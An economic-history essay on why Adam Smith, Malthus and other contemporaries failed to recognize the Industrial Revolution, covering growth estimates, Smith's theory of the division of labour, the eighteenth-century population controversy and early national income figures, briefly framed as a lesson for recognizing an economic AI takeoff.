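# Why contemporaries did not recognize the Industrial Revolution as it happened, and what this suggests about recognizing an AI takeoff

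## What changed in the British economy, and what there was to recognize

The Industrial Revolution is historians' name for the changes in Britain's technology, work and economic growth between about 1760 and 1860. British manufacturers moved spinning and weaving into factories, learned to drive machinery with steam, multiplied their output of coal and iron, and, towards the end of the period, built railways. According to Clark's *The British Industrial Revolution, 1760-1860* (2004), by 1850 Britain had 1.8 percent of the world's people but produced two-thirds of its coal and half of its cotton textiles and iron. Income per person, which had grown slowly and unreliably for centuries, began to grow faster and has kept growing since.

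In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, E. A. Wrigley counts the Industrial Revolution and the invention of farming as the two greatest transformations of human society since people lived by hunting and gathering. Yet hardly anyone at the time saw it that way. Wrigley remarks that ordinary people in the 1790s knew there was a revolution in France, but would have been astonished to learn that they were living through another one at home. It is harder to understand why the leading economists of the age, who studied the wealth of nations, also missed it and argued that nothing of the kind could happen.

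Some economists and AI researchers expect artificial intelligence to cause another lasting jump in growth, an "AI takeoff" in the economic sense. People might not recognize it any sooner than they recognized the Industrial Revolution.

### The economists and the machines

These were the classical economists, the British school that runs from Adam Smith to John Stuart Mill. Smith (1723–1790), a Scottish moral philosopher, published *The Wealth of Nations* in March 1776. Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), a clergyman, published the first edition of *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. David Ricardo (1772–1823) made a fortune on the stock exchange before he turned to theory, and published *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1817. Mill (1806–1873) wrote the *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), from which a generation of Victorians learned the subject.

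All four wrote after the machines had begun to arrive. In 1769, seven years before Smith's book, James Watt patented the separate condenser, which greatly reduced the fuel a steam engine burned, and Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, which spun cotton thread on rollers driven by a water wheel. Edmund Cartwright followed with a power loom in 1785, though power weaving took decades to spread. *Britain, China, and the Irrelevance of Stage Theories* (McCloskey 2009) points out that the heroic age of invention in cotton was over by the late 1780s, so the basic spinning machines were already familiar in Lancashire when Malthus published his *Essay*. Ricardo died two years before the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825. Malthus lived to see the Liverpool and Manchester line open in 1830, and Britain had thousands of miles of track by the time Mill published his *Principles*.

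Mokyr, following Wrigley, holds in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution* that Smith, Malthus and Ricardo knew the technology of their day as well as anyone. On this account, most political economists rejected the idea of endless growth largely on a priori grounds.

### How fast incomes grew

The economic historian Angus Maddison, who reconstructed national incomes for most of the world, estimated income per head in the United Kingdom at $1,250 in 1700, $1,706 in 1820, $2,330 in 1850 and $3,190 in 1870, in dollars of 1990 purchasing power. McCloskey prints the series with annual growth rates of 0.26 percent from 1700 to 1820, 1.0 percent from 1820 to 1850, and 1.5 percent from 1850 to 1870.

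Rates like these are easier to grasp as doubling times. A quantity that grows at *g* percent a year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*/100) years, or roughly 70 divided by *g*. British income per head would have taken about 267 years to double at its 1700–1820 growth rate, 70 years at the 1820–50 rate, and 47 years at the 1850–70 rate. It rose by about 37 percent in the 120 years from 1700 to 1820, by roughly the same proportion in the 30 years to 1850, and by roughly the same proportion again in the 20 years to 1870.

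None of this growth was fast by today's standards. According to the Economics Observatory, a British website on economic research, trend growth above 0.25 percent a year was rare or impossible before the Industrial Revolution, while anything under 2 percent is now considered disappointing.

Maddison's single figure for 1700–1820 averages over the decades in which the machines arrived, so it cannot show how growth changed over that time. *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2011) used farm accounts, probate inventories and the output records of separate industries to build the first annual estimate of gross domestic product for 1700–1870. Ricardo and his contemporaries had no such estimate. The table gives the paper's growth rates between ten-year averages. The last column converts the growth rate of income per head into a doubling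 time.

| Great Britain | Total output, % a year | Population, % a year | Income per head, % a year | Years for income per head to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700s to 1760s | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 315 |
| 1760s to 1780s | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 365 |
| 1780s to 1800s | 1.65 | 1.09 | 0.57 | 122 |
| 1800s to 1830s | 1.85 | 1.44 | 0.41 | 169 |
| 1830s to 1860s | 2.38 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 58 |

In an essay for VoxEU, Wrigley defines the growth that the Industrial Revolution made possible as a doubling of output every half-century or less. Total output was already growing that fast around 1800, at 1.65 percent a year, which doubles it in 42 years. But population growth absorbed most of the gain, and income per head did not grow by even 1 percent a year until the second quarter of the nineteenth century, in either series. Smith and Ricardo were dead by then, and Malthus saw only the first years.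 Of the four, only Mill spent a long adult life in an economy whose income per head was growing at anything like a modern rate.

The figures in Crafts (2020), *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, suggest how little change a person would have noticed over an ordinary career. In the fifty years after 1770, output per worker rose by 15.9 percent, and real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by about 12 percent. Crafts still thinks this was a good result, because population was growing at 1.13 percent a year, and the older economy could sustain only a little under 0.5 percent without a fall in wages. On the pre-industrial pattern, the extra people should have pushed real wages down by about a quarter. Much of what was new in 1820 was therefore that wages had not fallen, which would have been hard to notice.

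Another measure of the change is productivity growth, the growth of output from the same quantity of inputs. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) infer it for England from real wages and population since 1250. They find none before 1600, about 2 percent a decade from then until 1800, and 5 percent a decade between 1810 and 1860. Even at 5 percent a decade, productivity would take 142 years to double. The nineteenth-century estimate also depends heavily on the model, despite six centuries of data. Holding the importance of land in production constant, instead of letting it fall as coal and steam spread, raises the estimate to 16 percent a decade, about three times as high.

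Economic historians also still disagree about how quickly productivity growth rose. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) finds a gradual acceleration, while *The Industrial Revolution* (Clark, 2024) describes an English economy whose efficiency hardly grew before 1800 but was growing at modern rates by 1860.

### Cotton, iron and everything else

A few industries changed rapidly. In the 1780s a piece of cotton cloth sold for 70 or 80 shillings, which was two months' wages for a workingman. By the 1850s it cost around 5 shillings, a few days' wages. McCloskey attributes most of the fall in price to better machinery and organization, and very little to cheaper raw cotton. Productivity in cotton textiles grew by 2.6 percent a year from 1780 to 1860, which compounds to nearly an eightfold rise.

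Clark's figures show an even steeper fall in the cost of spinning. Turning raw cotton into a pound of yarn cost 9 shillings in 1784, a week's pay for an unskilled labourer, and 0.4 shillings in 1832, less than three hours' pay. British mills used 2.6 million pounds of raw cotton in 1760, 51.6 million in 1800 and 621 million in 1850. Manchester grew from 17,000 people at the start of this period to 180,000 by 1830.

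British iron output rose 56-fold between 1780 and 1860, or a little over 5 percent a year, but productivity rose only about two and a half times, as the price of wrought iron fell from £20 to £8 a ton. Ironmasters applied a somewhat improved process, puddling, on a vastly larger scale and crowded out Swedish imports. McCloskey uses the case to distinguish production from productivity, which matters for anyone trying to judge an economy from outside. A 56-fold rise in tonnage is far more conspicuous than a sevenfold or eightfold gain in efficiency, but it is weaker evidence that people have found a new way to grow.

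Most of the economy grew much more slowly than cotton and iron. Mokyr compares growth rates for 1700–1760 and 1760–1800. Growth in cotton output rose from 1.37 to 7.57 percent a year, and in iron from 0.60 to 4.10 percent. In linen it rose only from 1.25 to 1.44 percent, and in leather from 0.25 to 0.57 percent. A tanner or linen merchant in 1800 would have seen little in the trade's accounts to suggest a turning point in history. Farming still made up nearly a third of national income over the period 1780 to 1860 as a whole, and as late as 1851 slightly more people worked in domestic and personal service than in the whole textile industry.

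### Three things to recognize

"Seeing the Industrial Revolution" could therefore mean at least three things. An observer might notice new machines and industries, notice faster aggregate growth (growth in the output of the whole economy rather than one industry), or conclude that this growth would not stop. Many people got one of these right and the others wrong.

New machines were the easiest change to notice, because people could visit a mill or look at the price of cloth. To detect faster growth in the whole economy, someone would have had to add up cotton, linen, leather, wheat and domestic service, weight each by its size, divide by the population, and compare the result with the same figure for earlier years. The answer depends on which years are compared. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that income per head grew by 0.16 percent a year from 1801 to 1830 if they compare the two end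 years, and by 0.41 percent if they compare decade averages. Their series also shows output peaking and then falling relative to its trend fifteen times between 1781 and 1830. Those fluctuations would have made a trend of half a percent a year hard to detect even if contemporaries had had the series.

It was harder still to conclude that growth would last. Better figures would not have helped, because this was a claim about the future, and any figures that fit lasting growth up to a given year also fit a boom that is about to end. As Mokyr says, nobody in 1815 could tell whether the progress of manufactures was temporary or the start of something cumulative.

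Contemporaries could not have recognized the Industrial Revolution by the speed of growth alone, because England had grown as fast before. Income per head roughly doubled between 1270 and 1700, in spurts separated by long plateaus, according to *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2015). *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) finds that income per head grew slightly faster in the half-century after the Black Death, and again in the second half of the seventeenth century, than in the first half of the nineteenth. The new period differed because income per head rose while population rose too, a test that Broadberry takes from the economist Simon Kuznets. In the earlier spurts population had fallen, which left more land and capital for each survivor, but growth could not continue that way. Broadberry adds that the Industrial Revolution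 was less about growing faster than about avoiding the years of shrinkage that used to cancel the gains. People at the time could have confirmed that these reversals had stopped only by waiting.

Economists use the term "growth regime" (some writers on AI prefer "growth mode") for a long period in which an economy grows at a characteristic rate and for characteristic reasons. To recognize the Industrial Revolution as it happened, contemporaries would have had to identify a change of regime from the evidence available at the time. New machines and a few decades of faster growth were not enough to establish one. Contemporaries would also have needed grounds for thinking that the causes that had ended earlier periods of growth no longer applied.

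The classical economists had a good explanation for those old reasons in diminishing returns, the principle that each further unit of labour or capital applied to a fixed quantity of land adds less output than the one before. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate, from how wages changed when the Black Death killed much of the population, that a 1 percent rise in population on the same land lowered real wages by about 0.7 percent. At that rate, doubling the population with no improvement in technique would cut wages by 38 percent. An economy under that pressure heads towards what the classical economists called the stationary state, in which capital, population and output have all stopped growing.

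On this view, evidence of growth was no reason to doubt that growth would end. Wrigley points out that the faster an economy of the old kind grew, the sooner and more abruptly it would reach its limit. A contemporary who accepted the theory could have had perfect statistics, seen output accelerate in the 1790s, and concluded that the stationary state was getting closer. Wrigley therefore thinks historians should spend less effort on how the faster growth began and more on why it did not end. His own answer is that coal freed production from the limits of the land.

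The growth that Mill's generation lived through changed the world mainly because it continued. Maddison puts British income per person in 2001 at $20,127, sixteen times its level in 1700. Income multiplied about two and a half times by 1870 and more than six times after that, though its average yearly growth was no faster than in 1850–70.

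## Adam Smith in 1776: growth through the division of labour

Smith was more optimistic about growth than Malthus or Ricardo were later, but he too thought that a country could grow only so rich. In *The Wealth of Nations*, he explained growth mainly by the division of labour. People produce more when they split a job into narrower tasks, and they can split it further as they save more and find more customers.

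### From the pin workshop to the wealth of a nation

The first chapter, *Of the Division of Labor*, begins with a small pin workshop that Smith had seen. Making a pin took about eighteen operations, such as drawing out the wire, cutting it and grinding the point. Ten men with poor equipment shared these operations and made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith says an untrained man working alone could not have made twenty, and perhaps not even one. Dividing the work therefore multiplied output per man at least 240 times.

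Smith gives three reasons for the gain. People who do one thing all day get better at it. A blacksmith who had never made nails might make 200 or 300 bad ones in a day, while boys who had never done any other work could each make over 2,300. Workers also save the time they would have spent changing tools and places. Finally, they use machines, whose invention Smith credits largely to the division of labour, because a man who spends his life on one simple operation is likely to find an easier way of doing it. On early steam engines, or "fire-engines", a boy had to open and shut a valve at every stroke, until one boy who wanted to play tied the valve's handle to a moving part of the engine. Other improvements came from specialist machine makers and from "philosophers", now called scientists, whose work Smith saw dividing into branches like any other trade.

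Smith therefore treats invention mostly as a by-product of the division of labour. His theory gives no reason to expect a steady supply of new machines once people have divided labour as finely as they can.

How finely workers can divide their labour depends on how much they can sell. Smith imagines a nailer in the Scottish Highlands who could make a thousand nails a day, or 300,000 in a working year, but could not sell even one day's output there in a year. Cheap transport and open foreign markets make workers more productive by making it worthwhile to specialize. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books, drawing on work by the scholars Ronald Meek and Andrew Skinner, dates Smith's discovery of the connection between market size and specialization to his Glasgow lectures from 29 March to 5 April 1763.

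Specialized workers also need someone to pay for wire, tools and wages before any pins sell. Smith calls the fund that covers these expenses "stock", and later economists call it "capital". He argues that people must accumulate it before they can divide labour, and that it comes from saving. A merchant who spends less than he earns can hire more workers, or lend the money to someone who will.

Growth then leads to more growth. Saving adds to capital, which lets employers hire more people, give each a narrower job and buy better equipment, so each worker makes more. The extra output widens the market, because everyone has more to exchange, and leaves more income to save.

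### The full complement of riches

Smith explains in the chapter *Of the Profits of Stock* why this circle would not turn for ever. As capital accumulates, its owners compete with one another for workers and customers, so wages rise and profits fall. Higher wages allow labourers to bring up more children, and the population grows. In the end a country would acquire "that full complement of riches" which its soil, climate and position among other countries allowed. Its land would then support no more people and its trades could use no more capital. Competition for jobs would hold wages at the level that just kept the number of labourers constant, and competition between capitals would hold profits as low as they could go. (Ricardo later blamed the fall in profits on the rising cost of growing food.)

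Smith thought this limit was distant, and that governments could move it. He wrote that perhaps no country had ever reached it. China had long been stationary, but he blamed its laws, which shut out most foreign ships and left small owners at the mercy of officials. The same soil might have supported much more wealth under better institutions. Holland, where the government could borrow at 2 percent, seemed to him to be approaching the limit. England had further to go, and its wealth had been growing "faster and faster" since the time of Henry VIII.

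In 1776 Adam Smith, the first of the classical economists, wrote that growth was accelerating. He had no national accounts, and he had "no great faith in political arithmetick" (Manioudis and Yiardoglou 2026, *Adam Smith's Wealth of Nations and Economic History*), the statistics of the day. He inferred the growth of capital from interest rates instead. Parliament had lowered the legal maximum from 10 percent under Henry VIII to 5 percent under Queen Anne, and before the Seven Years' War sound private borrowers often paid 4 percent or less. Smith took low interest rates as a sign of low profits, and low profits alongside rising wages as a sign of abundant capital.

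Smith was describing a single unbroken advance since the time of Henry VIII, who died in 1547, more than two centuries before the factories. He was not reporting the start of the Industrial Revolution. He may not even have meant that the percentage rate of growth was rising. In the same chapter he says that a large capital with small profits generally increases faster than a small capital with large profits. This is true if the increase is measured in pounds. A capital of £1,000,000 earning 5 percent can add £50,000 in a year, while a capital of £100,000 earning 20 percent can add only £20,000, although the smaller one is growing four times as fast in percentage terms. Measured in pounds, a country could grow "faster and faster" while its percentage growth rate fell towards zero.

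Modern estimates do not show growth in income per head speeding up over Smith's lifetime either. On Broadberry's figures, income per head had grown faster in the later seventeenth century.

### Cheap watches

Smith did notice that some goods were getting much cheaper. In a passage headed *Effects of the Progress of Improvement Upon the Real Price of Manufactures*, he says that better machinery, greater skill and a better division of work reduce the labour needed to make almost every manufactured article. Furniture was an exception to the fall in prices because timber was becoming more expensive. Metal goods had fallen most in price. A watch movement that cost twenty pounds in the middle of the seventeenth century "may now perhaps be had for twenty shillings" (one pound), a fall of 95 percent. Cutlery, locks and other goods from Birmingham and Sheffield had become cheap enough to astonish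 foreign craftsmen, many of whom admitted they could not match them at double the price.

Kelly and Ó Gráda (2015), in *Adam Smith, Watch Prices, and the Industrial Revolution*, tested the claim about watches with the records of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Owners told the court what their stolen watches were worth, and the records contain more than 3,200 of these values from between 1685 and 1810. After allowing for inflation, Kelly and Ó Gráda find that the average price of a silver watch fell from around £6 in 1710 to around £2 in 1809. Fitting a constant percentage rate of decline to the data, they estimate that the prices of both silver and gold watches fell by 1.3 percent a year, or about three-quarters in a century.

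That is well short of 95 percent, but watches were also getting better. If a watch at the 75th percentile of price in the 1710s was no better than a middling one in the 1770s, the price of a watch of a given quality fell by 2 percent a year, or 87 percent in a century. The court records probably also understate the fall, because owners of cheap watches had less reason to pay for a prosecution. Smith was also writing about movements rather than whole watches, and when Kelly and Ó Gráda subtract the value of the silver in the case, the annual fall rises from 1.3 to 1.5 percent.

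They still call Smith's figure an exaggeration, because a fall of 95 percent in a century means 3 percent a year, faster than productivity grew even in cotton between 1780 and 1860. But Smith was comparing his own day with the middle of the previous century, about 125 years earlier, so the same fall works out at about 2.4 percent a year. The balance spring, which first made portable watches accurate enough to be useful, was also invented early in that period, and the court records before 1710 are too thin to show how prices changed. Smith's number was probably too high, but he was right that watches had become much cheaper.

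Most of the cost of a watch was labour, and real wages hardly changed over the period, so the fall in price implies a similar rise in output per watchmaker. Estimates of productivity growth for British industry as a whole in the late eighteenth century range from 0.26 to 0.63 percent a year. Watchmaking was therefore improving at least twice as fast as the average industry, and had been for decades before Arkwright built a mill. As watches became cheaper, the customers changed too. A middling silver watch cost a London building labourer more than four weeks' wages in the 1720s and about two in the 1790s. Workers, servants, artisans and lodgers made up 16 of the 202 owners whose status Kelly and Ó Gráda could identify between 1700 and 1730, and 61 of 137 in the early 1780s.

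The watchmakers managed this without steam or factories. They had machines for cutting gear wheels by the 1670s and, from about 1740, the clockmaker Benjamin Huntsman's uniform steel for springs, but they relied mostly on dividing the work. Artisans in cottages around Prescot, near Liverpool, each made a single part for others to assemble, and in 1817 a Coventry watchmaker counted 102 separate branches of the trade. In their working paper, Kelly and Ó Gráda conclude that the sustained technical progress historians associate with the Industrial Revolution began in England by the late seventeenth century. In the version published in 2016, they are more careful and limit the claim to one important sector, which is all that evidence about watches can support.

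Steep falls in the price of manufactured goods were therefore nothing new to Smith. If he had heard that Arkwright's rollers were making cotton yarn cheaper, he could have added yarn to his examples of watches and locks without changing his theory.

### The charge that he missed it

Smith's reputation has suffered more from his claim that the division of labour in cloth-making was nearly the same as a century earlier, and the machinery "not very different". He lists three great improvements in woollen manufacture since the fifteenth century: the spinning wheel, machines for winding yarn and setting up the loom, and the water-driven fulling mill, which thickened cloth, a job people had previously done by treading on it. All three were old by 1776. He never mentions the spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once, or Arkwright's water frame.

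In *The Vested Interests and the Common Man* (1919), the American economist Thorstein Veblen criticized Smith for writing about industry in terms that belonged to an older order. Veblen remarked that some of the most important beginnings of the Industrial Revolution "passed immediately under [Smith's] eyes", and that Smith had reportedly taken a personal interest in at least one of the great inventions. The historian Richard Koebner made a similar criticism in a 1959 article.

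Caton (1985) goes furthest, arguing in *The Preindustrial Economics of Adam Smith* that *The Wealth of Nations* "does not recognize the fact of industrial production". He argues that Smith's theory of price leaves out the most distinctive feature of industrial markets, which is that technology keeps lowering unit costs as output grows. He reads the book as a case for an egalitarian capitalism of farmers, in the spirit of the physiocrats, the French economists who treated land as the source of wealth.

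In the passage on watches, Smith says that better machinery and organization lower the real cost of nearly all manufactures, even when wages rise, which is hard to reconcile with Caton's claim about prices. In the chapter on pins, Smith adds that farming gains less than manufacturing from the division of labour, so the corn of a rich country is often no cheaper than that of a poor one. Caton's claim about pace and scale is better supported, since Smith describes prices that fall "gradually" as a country improves. Smith also did rank farming above manufacturing as a use for capital. Caton cites four early critics of Smith in support, among them Alexander Hamilton, the first US treasury secretary, and the German economist Friedrich List. But Smith died in 1790, while Hamilton's report on manufactures dates from 1791 and List's main work from 1841, so these critics had seen things that Smith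 could not have.

Kindleberger (1984), in *Was Adam Smith a Monetarist or a Keynesian?*, recalled having suggested that Smith was "totally unaware" of the technological changes around him. The economic historian had made the suggestion in Glasgow in 1976, at the bicentenary celebration of *The Wealth of Nations*, and drew strong protests from two fellow historians, Asa Briggs and R. M. Hartwell. Kindleberger advised his students to read some of the book every night, but he thought that Smith, like anyone else, sometimes overlooked things. He gave another example. Smith supposed that Dutch merchants unloaded Baltic grain in Amsterdam before sending it on to Italy because they were uneasy at being parted from their capital. Their reason was in fact technical, as they were repacking the grain so that it would not catch fire in the Mediterranean heat.

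Samuel Hollander defends Smith in *The Economics of Adam Smith* (1973), giving technical change a larger role in Smith's thinking than the critics do. Kelly and Ó Gráda's results give this reading some support. Smith had noticed a real and rapid advance in an industry that most modern histories of the period leave out. Part of the criticism of him amounts to saying that he chose different examples than later historians did.

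Emma Rothschild explains Smith's omissions differently. She points out in *Adam Smith* (2020) that about a third of *The Wealth of Nations* concerns empire, or at least trade with America, Africa and Asia. While Smith was writing, the East India Company took over the finances of Bengal and the Atlantic slave trade expanded sharply. In 1772 a former student of his, whose family was heavily involved in colonial business, called the period "these golden times". If asked what was transforming the world economy, Smith would probably have talked about ships and trading companies.

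### Was it too early to see?

The simplest defence of Smith is that he wrote too soon. Some contributors to the bicentenary volumes take this view, according to The New York Review of Books, and it can be checked against the dates of the main inventions.

| Invention | Date | In commercial use by March 1776? |
|---|---|---|
| Iron smelting with coke | 1709 | Yes, widely from the 1750s |
| Newcomen's steam engine | 1712 | Yes, for pumping mines |
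| Flying shuttle, for faster hand weaving | 1733 | Yes |
| Huntsman's crucible steel | about 1740 | Yes, for springs and tools |
| Spinning jenny | 1760s, patent 1770 | Yes, mainly in Lancashire |
| Arkwright's water frame | patent 1769 | Yes, in a few mills |
| Watt's engine with separate condenser | patent 1769 | Barely: the first engines started work that month |
| Crompton's mule, for fine cotton yarn | 1779 | No |
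| Watt's engine for turning machinery | 1781–82 | No |
| Cort's puddling process for wrought iron | 1784 | No |
| Cartwright's power loom | 1785 | No |

The defence works well for steam. In 1776 steam engines pumped water, as they had for sixty years, and none yet drove a spinning mill. The defence also works for wrought iron and power weaving, but it is weaker for spinning, since the jenny and the water frame had both been in use for several years. Those machines spun cotton, though, which was still a small trade, and Smith's remark about unchanged machinery concerned wool. He had also written parts of the book well before it appeared. A note he later added to the chapter on wages dates one passage to 1773, when Arkwright's first water-driven mill had hardly begun production.

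According to Kennedy (2005), in *What Industrial Revolution?*, James Watt worked from 1756 to 1765 in an instrument workshop at Glasgow University, a few yards from the rooms where Smith lectured. Kennedy observes that even Watt had no idea what would come of his tinkering, and doubts that any of Smith's other contemporaries did. In his Glasgow lectures, Smith had taught that societies pass through four stages, living first by hunting, then by herding, then by farming and finally by commerce, with no fifth stage for an industrial society.

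Smith's later editions are harder to excuse. He saw four more through the press, in 1778, 1784, 1786 and 1789, and by the last of them every invention in the table existed. He revised other parts of the book. In 1778 he became a commissioner of customs in Scotland, and Manioudis and Yiardoglou trace most of the additions of 1784 to what he learned there about duties, export bounties and the history of trading companies. In 1786 he thanked an Amsterdam banker, Henry Hope, for information about the city's bank. He also updated small details. According to the editorial notes in the AdamSmithWorks text, the note about 1773 first referred to the "present disturbances" in America, and Smith changed this to the "late disturbances" after the war. But he left the passages on pins and watches unchanged, and in the 1789 edition he still wrote that the machinery for making cloth was much the same as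 a century before.

Smith corrected "present" to "late", so he could have corrected that too. He may not have known about the new machines, but by 1789 this is unlikely for a customs commissioner with friends in Glasgow's merchant houses. More probably, he did not think they mattered to his argument. He was revising what he described to a friend as a "very violent attack" on Britain's commercial system, and cotton mills neither strengthened nor weakened that attack.

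In 1776 Smith overlooked only some new machines in a small industry. The best modern estimates show no rise in the growth of income per head until the 1780s, so he could not have missed one. By 1789 there was considerably more to see, and his silence about it was a real lapse, though more of attention than of theory. His serious mistake was to expect that growth would eventually stop. Visiting Arkwright's mill could not have corrected it, because he would have seen another trade in which people were dividing labour and improving their tools.

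The later history of watchmaking would not have changed Smith's mind, because the division of labour made watches cheaper for more than a century and then reached a limit, much as his theory implied. By the 1820s, Kelly and Ó Gráda report, English watchmakers had taken their methods about as far as they would go, and cheap imports from the Continent were putting many of them out of work. Swiss and later American firms went on to make watches in new ways and overtook the English trade.

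## What the available figures showed, 1770 to 1835

Smith had little faith in political arithmetic, and the figures of his day were unreliable. The British government did not know the size of its population, and from the early 1770s until 1801, well-informed writers disagreed about whether it was growing or shrinking. Without a population figure, nobody could work out income per head.

### The population controversy

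Richard Price (1723–1791), a dissenting minister who also worked on life insurance, believed that the population of England and Wales had fallen by nearly a quarter since the Revolution of 1688 and was still falling. A bill for an annual count of the people had failed in 1753, so Price estimated the population from the number of houses, as D. O. Thomas explains in *Richard Price and the Population Controversy*. For 1690 he used 1,319,215 houses, which the economist Charles Davenant had drawn from hearth tax records. For 1777 he used 952,734, as reported by the officials who collected the taxes on houses and windows. At five people to a house, his estimates fell from 6.6 million to less than 4.8 million.

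The farming writer Arthur Young disputed both numbers. He suspected that Davenant's "houses" were families, several of which might share a building, and later scholars have agreed with him. He also thought the recent tax returns were inaccurate, and asked how a shrinking population could have nearly trebled its foreign trade and paid almost seven times as much excise as before.

In 1781 two more critics published local evidence. William Wales, a mathematics teacher who had sailed with Captain Cook, wrote to parishes for their registers of births and burials. He concluded that the population of 142 parishes had grown in the ratio of 10 to 7 since the early 1740s. One minister he asked for help objected by citing the Bible verse in which Satan provokes David to number Israel, but Wales persuaded him.

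John Howlett, a clergyman, corrected the tax returns by comparing them with independent counts. In a set of places, these counts had found 29,261 houses where the tax officials had listed only 17,225. Howlett assumed that the officials had missed the same proportion everywhere, probably because householders were avoiding the tax, so he multiplied the national total by 1.7 to get 1.6 million houses. He then assumed rather more than five people per house, added an allowance for soldiers, prisoners and others who did not live in houses, and estimated the population in 1780 at nearly nine million.

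Howlett and Price used the same kind of tax return, but their population estimates differed by about four million. Later estimates for 1780 lie between 7.5 and 8 million, so Howlett's figure was too high by a million or more, but it was much closer than Price's, and he was right that the population was growing.

Price could explain away most of the evidence against him. He thought luxury and city life discouraged marriage and shortened lives, so when he saw new buildings going up all over London, he concluded that fewer people were taking up more rooms. He assumed the death rate never changed, so he took a fall in London's burials as proof that its population had fallen. The politician William Eden replied that burials had risen if averaged over different years. Yet Price campaigned for a proper national register of births, marriages and deaths, and wrote in 1783 that if it proved him wrong,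 "I shall rejoice in my own confutation."

The preacher John Wesley, who travelled for most of his life, thought Price's theory absurd. He had seen Birmingham, Sheffield, Manchester and Liverpool growing, and many villages too. But a reader who relied on the published evidence could easily lean towards Price. Malthus did so in 1798, the year he published his theory of population. He wrote that Price's case was nearer to being proved than Howlett's, and guessed that the truth lay between them, which would mean that population had grown very slowly since 1688 compared with wealth.

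The first census settled the matter in 1801, when its director, John Rickman, calculated a population of 9.17 million for England and Wales, nearly twice Price's figure for 1777. A single count cannot show a trend, so Rickman also collected old entries from the parish registers. Wrigley (2006), in *English county populations in the later eighteenth century*, notes that Rickman meant from the start to trace past growth as well as count the living. He scaled the 1801 population backwards in proportion to the register entries and arrived at about 5.5 million people in 1700 and 8 million in 1780. The method worked far less well for Scotland, where only 99 of 900 parishes could supply the information, according to *The Drive to Measure Population Growth*, a history of the early censuses.

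Rickman's figures imply that population grew by 0.5 percent a year from 1700 to 1780 and by 0.7 percent a year after that. The next two censuses confirmed the growth, showing increases of 14 percent by 1811 and a further 18 percent by 1821. Population was the first national total whose growth contemporaries could measure. But anyone who compared Howlett's estimate for 1780 with the 1801 census would have wrongly concluded that population had hardly grown for twenty years.

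### Estimates of national income

William Petty, a physician and surveyor, made the first known estimate of England's national income in 1665, and put it at £40 million. Gregory King, a herald, made a much more detailed one for 1688. He listed the families of England by rank, from lords down to vagrants, gave each rank an average income and expenditure, and added them up. He calculated that well over half of all families spent more than they earned and so were "decreasing the wealth of the kingdom".

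Deane (1965), in *The First Industrial Revolution*, found that pamphleteers in the 1740s still quoted Petty's and King's figures to describe the economy of their own day. The pamphleteers saw no sign that it had grown since Petty and King wrote, and Deane thinks they were broadly right.

Arthur Young made the next well-known attempt in *A Six Months Tour Through the North of England* (1770). He estimated that England had 32 million acres of land, 111,498 farms and a total rent of £16 million a year. Young scaled up from the many farms he had visited on his travels, because nobody had counted them all.

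War with France then led William Pitt, the prime minister, to introduce an income tax in 1799, and he had to forecast how much it would raise. *Measuring the national wealth in late-18th century Britain* (Thompson, 2011) compares Pitt's estimate of the national income, £125 million, with three others: Henry Beeke's £209–217 million, Benjamin Bell's £236–243 million, and £222 million from Patrick Colquhoun, a London magistrate. Pitt had exempted labourers' wages from his tax, and the others made more comprehensive estimates, partly to cast doubt on his forecast. Bell and Beeke also disagreed about how much land and labour the country had, and both were largely guessing about the population.

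Even without Pitt's figure, the highest estimate was 16 percent above the lowest. According to Broadberry and colleagues, income per head was growing by about 0.57 percent a year at the time, so it would have taken about 26 years to grow by 16 percent.

In papers published in 1955 and 1956, Deane reworked the old estimates to fit modern definitions of national income. The table uses her results as they appear in *What Was the UK GDP Then?*, a study for the website MeasuringWorth. It adds estimates by two later writers, Joseph Lowe and Pablo Pebrer. The last column gives the annual growth rate that the figures imply.

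| Year | Territory | Contemporary source | National income, £ million | Implied growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | England and Wales | King | 48 | – |
| about 1770 | England and Wales | Young | 130 | 1.2 |
| about 1798 | England and Wales | Beeke and Bell | 200 | 1.5 |
| 1812 | England and Wales | Colquhoun | 248 | 1.5 |
| about 1800 | Great Britain | Beeke and Bell | 228 | – |
| 1812 | Great Britain | Colquhoun | 330 | 3.1 |
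| 1822 | Great Britain | Lowe | 288 | −1.3 |
| about 1831 | Great Britain | Pebrer | 424 | 4.4 |

On these figures, Great Britain's income grew by 3.1 percent a year up to 1812, shrank for ten years, and then grew by 4.4 percent a year. Broadberry and colleagues find no such pattern in their series, in which output grew by an average of 1.85 percent a year from the 1800s to the 1830s. Much of the difference arises because every figure in the table is in the money of its own year, and prices rose steeply during the war and fell after it. Contemporaries would have needed a price index to remove that effect, and the government did not publish one.

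Changes of method made the estimates just as hard to compare. Beeke and Bell added up incomes, Young and Colquhoun added up what each industry produced, and King's figures combine income with spending. Deane converted Pebrer's estimate for the United Kingdom into one for Great Britain by assuming that income per head in Ireland was two-thirds of the average. Her two figures for 1812 both come from Colquhoun. Subtracting the figures for England and Wales from those for Great Britain gives an income for Scotland that appears to almost treble in about twelve years, from £28 million to £82 million. Scotland's income did not grow that much, so most of the rise must come from how Deane adjusted the estimates.

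Colquhoun's work was the most ambitious. In his *Treatise on the Population, Wealth, Power and Resources of the British Empire* (1814), he tried to value everything the empire owned and produced, and also marvelled at the progress of manufactures. According to the review article *Measuring British Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Giffen, a leading Victorian statistician, found many of the treatise's details "fanciful".

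In a later article, *The first income tax, political arithmetic, and the measurement of economic growth* (2012), Thompson argues that these writers described the economy in ways that supported their views about who ought to pay tax, and that they mostly had no interest in structural change, such as a shift from farming to industry. None of them was trying to measure how fast the economy was growing, and nobody could calculate a growth rate by comparing their estimates.

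### Cotton in the customs records

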